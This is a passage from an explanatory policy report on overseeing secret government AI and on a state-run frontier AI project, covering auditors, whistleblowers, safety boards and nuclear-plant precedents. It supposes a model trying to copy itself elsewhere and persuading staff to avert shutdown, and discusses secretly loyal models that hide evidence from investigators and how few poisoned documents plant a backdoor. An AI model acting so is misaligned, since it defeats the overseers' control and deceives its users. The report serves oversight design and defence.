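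The staff may be right about the FBI. But a full board would have included members who could dissent in public, as members of earlier boards did, and readers could have compared their arguments. Deeks's proposed board of AI experts could also lose its members to dismissal unless the law protected them and the courts upheld that protection.

India has no equivalent commissioner. Senior civil servants approve most requests to intercept communications, and a committee of other civil servants reviews them.

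### Auditors and inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside US agencies, so they can often see things that an outside auditor can't, and they also report to Congress. The heads of the Pentagon, CIA and NSA can block some investigations on national security grounds, though Congress then has to be told. An inspector general can recommend that an agency stop using a model but can't order it to. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

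The GAO is more independent because it belongs to Congress. Its counterparts in Britain, France and India also audit military spending, and could examine whether a system that a ministry paid for works. None of these auditors routinely tests AI models or can shut one down. They would be most useful for checking whether an agency ran its own tests.

### Information requests, the press and whistleblowers

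A member of the public can ask a US agency for documents about its models, but the agency can withhold classified ones. It can also refuse to confirm or deny that the documents exist, so the requester may not learn whether the agency has a model at all. Britain's freedom of information law excludes its intelligence agencies but covers the Ministry of Defence, which must weigh many refusals against the public interest.

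India's Right to Information Act exempts listed security organisations, including the defence research organisation DRDO, from most requests. The exemption doesn't cover allegations of corruption or human rights violations. The army isn't on the list, but it can refuse requests if disclosure would harm national security. Documents about a model that DRDO built should therefore be harder to get than documents about an identical one that the army built, which is unusual because the builder doesn't normally matter.

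Journalists can investigate without permission, but they usually need a source. The news site Motherboard revealed in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Much of what the public knows about American surveillance comes from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

An employee who works on a secret model may understand it better than any commissioner, but will have difficulty finding someone to tell about a problem. US intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, and the law forbids retaliation. But if they give classified material to a journalist, they can go to prison, and the courts have not accepted a public-interest defence.

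Britain's Official Secrets Act has no such defence either, though staff can take concerns to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. French intelligence staff can report unlawful surveillance to the CNCTR. The 2026 bill would also require current and former staff to submit books and other works about their service to a minister before showing them to anyone else. The minister could ask for changes and, as a last resort, forbid publication. India's parliament passed a whistleblower law in 2014, but the government had not brought it into force a decade later.

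### What can China's inspectors replace?

The Central Military Commission has its own discipline inspectors and auditors. They can enter military organisations, question officers and seize records, and the party can remove a general or cancel a project based on what they find. In 2023 the department that buys the PLA's weapons publicly asked for reports of procurement corruption going back to 2017.

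These inspectors can do some of an auditor's work. They might catch an officer who took a bribe to accept a faulty targeting system, or a supplier that faked test results. In some respects they have more power than the GAO, which can only recommend changes.

China's inspectors look mainly for corruption, disloyalty and disobedience. If the commission approved a model that wrongly identified civilians as fighters, an officer who used it as instructed would not have broken any rule. The inspectors also answer to the leaders who ordered the system, so they can't represent the people it harms or stand in for the independent courts and press that China lacks.

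### What can outsiders learn about a company?

An AI company's customers can test its products themselves. A hospital can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and an independent researcher can test one and publish the results. Neither can inspect the model's weights or training data, or test models that the company keeps for its own staff. But almost no one outside government can do even this much testing on a classified model.

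Investors can demand information before they put in money. A company that sells shares on a stock exchange must also disclose important risks to the public and can be sued for misleading statements. A company without publicly traded shares can keep much more to itself.

Courts can force a company to hand over documents, even if they contain trade secrets. A judge may keep those secrets out of the public record, but the other side's lawyers and experts can usually see them. Only the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, and it can sometimes intervene in a private lawsuit to do so. Much of what is known about Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

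Staff at commercial AI companies can also speak more freely than staff on secret government projects, though they still take some risk. Google's employees could protest against Project Maven without risking prison. But until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. California's SB 53 now protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

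Companies also keep secrets. Anthropic, for example, redacted the evidence that METR found most informative. The public has no general right to request a company's documents. When a company builds a model for an intelligence agency, its trade secrets can add to the government's secrecy. Deeks warns that contractors might resist sharing their data or algorithms even with the agency that hired them.

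### Are governments more answerable than companies?

Defenders of state control can point out that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. A legislature can also cut an agency's budget, and constitutional rights limit the state in ways they don't limit private firms. For example, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the FBI but generally not to a company that collects its customers' data. A French intelligence service needs the prime minister's permission to run an algorithm, whereas a company can often release a new product without permission.

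This is a strong argument about who has the right to decide, and in France it has had practical results. But elections and budgets work as checks only if someone learns what the agency did. It helps that a few legislators can read secrets on the public's behalf, but they can't tell voters what they found or ask independent experts to test it.

The unpublished court opinion shows how hard it is for people outside the government to check a secret system. In April 2026, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked the government to declassify it within 15 days. By November the government still hadn't published it, even though EPIC reported growing pressure on Congress to bring back Section 702. Voters could contact their representatives about the surveillance programme, but they couldn't find out whether its software had been fixed.

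## Would a state-run frontier AI project be safer than a commercial one?

A single government project would probably protect its models from theft better than companies do today, but it is much less clear that it would be safer in other ways. The government would be both building the most powerful AI and judging whether it was safe. It previously held both roles at its nuclear weapons plants, with poor results.

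Under the proposal, the US government would bring the development of the most capable AI into one project that it controls. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Companies would work for the project or stop training frontier models.

### Who has proposed it?

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read essay that the government would take control of frontier AI within a few years.

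Other supporters' reasons have little to do with China. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman mused in 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) hope that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of profit. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and doesn't want a few rich owners to control it.

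Adam Thierer argues against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political control. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, also fears nationalisation, and Fortune (2026) quoted him warning other technology leaders that its supporters had the momentum.

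No government is publicly known to have started a state-run frontier AI project. The Genesis Mission combines the Energy Department's computers and scientific models, but it relies on companies for frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take shares in them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

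A government stake in an AI company would still be very different from a state-run project. If the government owned a tenth of OpenAI, it would share in the profits, but the company's managers would still decide what to train and how to test it.

The government might not need to buy the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to reserve so many chips for a government project that no company could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether the act allows this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought nationalisation very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke fierce legal opposition. Politicians now take the idea more seriously, but both obstacles remain.

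### Would it slow the race?

AI companies compete to release better models, so each has a reason to cut its safety work short when a rival is about to overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company weaken its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single government project could set one rule for when to stop, and no domestic rival would gain by ignoring it.

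Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions how much merging companies into one project would help. Regulation could reduce competitive pressure without a merger. Competition also does some good, because companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. A single project would have no domestic rival looking for its mistakes.

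The effect on the US lead over China is harder to predict. The United States might get further ahead by pooling its AI chips, and a large lead would give it time to be careful. If it were a year ahead, it could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first. But China might respond by merging its own AI companies, and the lead could shrink to, say, two months. American leaders would also find it hard to pause a project they had justified to the public as a way to beat China.

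They might also misjudge how close China was. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She proposes that the people who track China's AI should work separately from those building America's, so that nobody can exaggerate the threat to speed up their own project.

### Would it be harder to steal from?

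The case for a state project is strongest on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that calls for better protection of AI research, describes every leading American lab as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but a company would probably struggle to keep out a determined foreign government.

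RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. A developer at the third level could probably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached it. The fifth level is meant to withstand a multi-year operation by 1,000 people with a budget of nearly $1 billion, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

At the highest levels of security, staff might need intrusive background checks and permission to travel, and they might have to leave their phones outside a cramped, windowless office. A company that imposed these rules alone could lose its best people to a rival. But as Forethought points out, the government could impose them on every frontier company at once without taking over any of them. Forethought adds that a single project would be a more tempting target, so China might try harder to steal from it.

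### Who would control it?

Supporters of public control argue that a few executives should not make decisions that could affect everyone. But a president could also misuse a project this powerful, and if there were only one project, some of the people best placed to notice such misuse would be gone.

Suppose a company trained its chatbot to favour the government before an election. Engineers at rival companies could test it and publish what they found, and users could switch to another chatbot. If the government ran the only frontier project, most people able to detect the bias would work for it. Forethought also expects the public would get weaker AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best models.

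The government could reduce these dangers by letting several companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by banning the project from political lobbying. But officials could drop those rules later. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, and stresses that nobody should be confident either way.

### Seven safety features

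Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't take a position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but she proposes seven features to make a government project less dangerous if the country does so.

| Feature | What it involves | Existing practice it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report regularly, after large increases in computing power, and when a model shows a listed capability. Staff get a protected way to object | The US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president |
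| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt a training run, but longer pauses need senior approval | Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can stop |
| Board oversight | A civilian board of experts can block new training or new uses of a model inside the project | The civilian nuclear regulator |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
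| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for crises such as stolen weights | The Pentagon's former Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI | Joint US and Soviet work on detecting nuclear tests |
| Automated research plan | The project limits how far AI can speed up its own development and plans safety research for AI to do | OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment programme |

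Suppose an engineer notices that a half-trained model seems to be trying to copy itself to another computer. She tells a designated colleague, who stops the training run. That colleague doesn't talk to the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to prevent a shutdown. The engineer might have an hour to explain her concern to the audit and risk teams. If they take it seriously, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours.

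To start again, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The project would also need a safety case before training a model, fine-tuning it, or letting its own staff use it, and whenever it gave the model more access or computing power. More than a simple majority of the board would have to approve each step.

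This is stricter than commercial practice, where companies mostly write their own safety frameworks and decide whether they have met them. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so her rules would probably force the project to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that had created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to change the rules instead.

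The board would also be vulnerable to political pressure. Congress would give it legal powers, and the president would choose its members with the Senate's approval. Even so, a president might try to dismiss members for voting against a training run. Trump has already dismissed members of the privacy board. The proposal also limits the board to technical safety, so it could stop the project from training a model but would have no say in whether the military used a finished one against another country.

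The seven features draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper doesn't name the experts, give their number, explain how she chose them or separate their ideas from hers. The features are therefore proposals to judge on their merits, and the list isn't good evidence of what experts in general think.

### Could officials make a model secretly loyal to them?

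A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to serve a particular person or group without its other users knowing. Suppose the head of a government project has a few trusted engineers train the project's model to protect him. The model works normally for thousands of officials, but when an investigator uses it to search for evidence of misconduct by the project head, it leaves out the most damaging documents.

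A loyal model would be more dangerous than one with a simple backdoor, which misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. The loyal model would have to work out what would help its master in each new situation, and hide what it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne thought that existing models could not yet do this but might be able to soon.

The paper discusses threats from foreign spies, terrorists, misaligned AI systems and dishonest employees, and it singles out company executives. A chief executive can often override security controls, present unusual access as legitimate and influence an internal investigation. The paper doesn't discuss government officials as a threat of this kind, but the same reasoning applies to them, and a senior official could also classify the evidence.

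Planted training material can be very hard to find. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 documents, containing about 287,000 word fragments in total, to put a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a filter caught 99.9% of the planted text, an attacker would need to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million fragments, to get the same amount through. That would still be about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion fragments a very large model might learn from.

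That calculation assumes an outsider who plants text on the public internet, a method that may be too crude to create a sophisticated loyalty. An insider could do better by studying the filter and then putting the material into the smaller, private datasets that developers use for fine-tuning.

Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers of protection for what they call AI integrity, meaning that nobody has made secret or unauthorised changes to a model. The first is to secure the computers so that no single person can change the training data or install a new model. Staff would also calculate a short code, called a hash, from the approved weights. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so staff could tell if someone had swapped the model.

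As a second layer, the organisation records where the training data came from and searches the data for planted material. Auditors then test the finished model and examine its internal workings. Finally, in case these checks missed something, the organisation monitors the model in use and limits what the model can do by itself.

All of these methods need much more work. A hash can show that officials are using the approved model, but not that the model is loyal to the public. Some recent ways of planting data have also defeated filters designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked.

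Banerjee and Aarne want the government to help protect AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' computers to find weaknesses, NIST would write security standards, and the Department of Homeland Security would share warnings about attacks. This makes sense if the attacker is China, but a government project would face a further problem if the attackers are senior American officials, because the investigators may report to them.

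They also suggest that agencies buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. That would be impossible at the frontier if there were only one project. Someone outside the project's chain of command, such as Congress's auditors, would need a protected copy of the training records and the ability to test the model, so that the project head couldn't hide evidence just by controlling his own staff.

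### An allied project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and AI companies, instead of a purely national or purely commercial project. The partners would build huge computing centres and train frontier models together. He compares this to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which Lockheed Martin led the work and allied governments shared the cost. He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

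He ranks the three kinds of project from 1, the best, to 3, the worst.

| Quality | Private project | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate rather than an answer. They show that state control could improve some kinds of safety and worsen others. He thinks a national project would be safer than a private one because it would face less commercial pressure, but that it would be easier to misuse and more likely to start a conflict.

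The partnership would begin with an agreement on funding, location and the companies involved. It would then train one frontier model as a pilot, with risk assessments throughout, and expand only if the pilot succeeded. Later it could absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by becoming the only buyer of the most advanced chips. Finally, it would share some evidence about its training runs with rivals such as China, to reassure them that it wasn't preparing a surprise attack.

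Belfield expects an allied project to be more open than the Manhattan Project, which the government hid from the vice president and nearly all of Congress. Allies and companies would want to know what they were paying for, so parliaments in several countries would debate the project. A president would also find it harder to do something reckless in secret if other governments were watching.

But he expects the United States to make the final decisions, while the allies would mostly be informed or consulted. Their main power would be the threat to leave, which would be strong at the start because the project would need Dutch and Taiwanese companies to make its chips. The threat would weaken once the United States had the chips, the finished model and the computing centres on its own soil. The allies would have more influence over safety if their agreement let them block a training run.

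Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also tentatively favours such a project, but raises concerns about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. It compares the project with well-regulated private development, which is a fairer comparison than with today's companies.

### The nuclear weapons plants

American nuclear history allows a comparison between a commercial industry with an outside regulator and a secret state programme without one. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and licensed private reactors. It also made the country's nuclear weapons, but it didn't need a licence for its own weapons plants. Outside licensing, with its public documents and hearings, seemed impractical because of secrecy and the Cold War demand for more warheads.

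In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in two because it decided that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed commercial reactors. The weapons plants went to another agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, and the NRC got no general power to license them. The department set its own safety rules for the plants and hired contractors to run them.

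At Hanford, in Washington state, underground tanks leaked about a million gallons of radioactive waste. People living near a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, learned in 1984 that it had released uranium dust and contaminated nearby wells. In 1988 congressional committees released a contractor's memo listing 30 serious incidents over several decades at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina. The public had never heard about most of these incidents.

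The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 prompted a review of American weapons reactors by the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1987 that the Energy Department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, partly because they had more technical expertise than its own staff. The department therefore had little independent knowledge of whether its plants were safe.

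Congress responded in September 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can come from the same party. Congress gave the board the power to enter the plants, demand documents, hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

The board can't license a plant, fine a contractor or order anyone to stop work. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond publicly but can reject them after giving reasons. If the danger is severe and immediate, the board also sends the recommendation to the president, who decides what to do.

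Publicity gives the board influence beyond its formal powers, because an energy secretary who ignores a published warning will get the blame if an accident follows. But the board depends on access to information and facilities, which the department restricted in a 2018 order. Congress had to strengthen the board's legal rights the following year.

In 1995, a government advisory committee recommended that outside regulators take over oversight of nearly all nuclear safety at the Department of Energy. The department tested regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a few sites, then dropped the idea in 1999.

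Military purpose alone doesn't explain why the weapons plants weren't licensed, because the NRC, a civilian regulator, licenses a government-owned reactor that does weapons work. Since 2003 the United States has made tritium, a gas used in its warheads, in a Tennessee power reactor owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation.

This history can't prove that licensing would have prevented the damage. The weapons plants were older than most commercial reactors and did different, often dirtier work. NRC licensing also didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But that accident quickly led to a public investigation and new rules, while some problems at the weapons plants stayed hidden for decades.

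### Britain, France and India

Britain has gone furthest in applying civilian regulation to nuclear warhead production. Since 1997, its civilian nuclear regulator has licensed the main sites where the Atomic Weapons Establishment makes warheads. A separate regulator inside the Ministry of Defence covers the weapons themselves and the navy's reactors. The sites still needed their civilian licences after the ministry took direct ownership of the establishment in 2021.

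France separates civil and military nuclear oversight more fully. An independent authority regulates its power stations, while a special delegate oversees the secret defence sites. The delegate is independent of the sites' operators but answers to ministers in the government that wants the weapons.

In 2000, two years after testing nuclear weapons, India removed its main nuclear weapons laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, from the civilian regulator's oversight, and the centre set up its own safety council. In 2003 six workers at one of its reprocessing plants received high doses of radiation, and the public learned of the accident only months later. The civilian regulator might not have prevented the accident, but the laboratory would have found it harder to stay silent.

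### How far does the comparison with AI go?

A state AI project would share several weaknesses with the nuclear plants. Its leaders would want results quickly, secrecy would hide their mistakes, and the officials in charge might understand the technology less than the contractors did. This gap in knowledge could be worse with AI, because the government would have to recruit most of its experts from the companies whose work it was judging.

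The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1974, regulated commercial reactors but not nuclear weapons plants. American AI companies have no equivalent regulator today, so moving their work into the government wouldn't remove it from strong outside regulation. It would remove the weaker duties in California's and New York's laws, along with much of the outside testing and commercial competition.

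Engineers also understand nuclear hazards much better than AI hazards. An inspector can measure radiation in a well, and the NRC can require a reactor design to keep the expected frequency of a large meltdown below once in 10,000 years, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model that might deceive its operators. Even a board with full legal power to block a model would therefore have to decide on uncertain evidence.

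Nuclear contamination stays in the ground, where later inspectors can find it, but a model that quietly gave an official biased advice might leave no trace unless someone had kept its records. A nuclear accident can spread across borders, but a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied and run somewhere else.

An AI model should be easier to inspect than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because it can be copied. Inspectors can't take a reactor away to find out what makes it fail, but the government could give an independent board a copy of a model on secure computers. The board could then ask the model millions of questions and examine its weights without interrupting the project's work.

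An AI board would have to work much faster than the nuclear board, whose recommendations can take months to get a response and years to carry out. Those delays are tolerable for a plant that runs for decades, but an AI project could replace a model before responding to the board's questions about it. The board would therefore need the power to delay training until the project answered its questions, not just the power to give advice.
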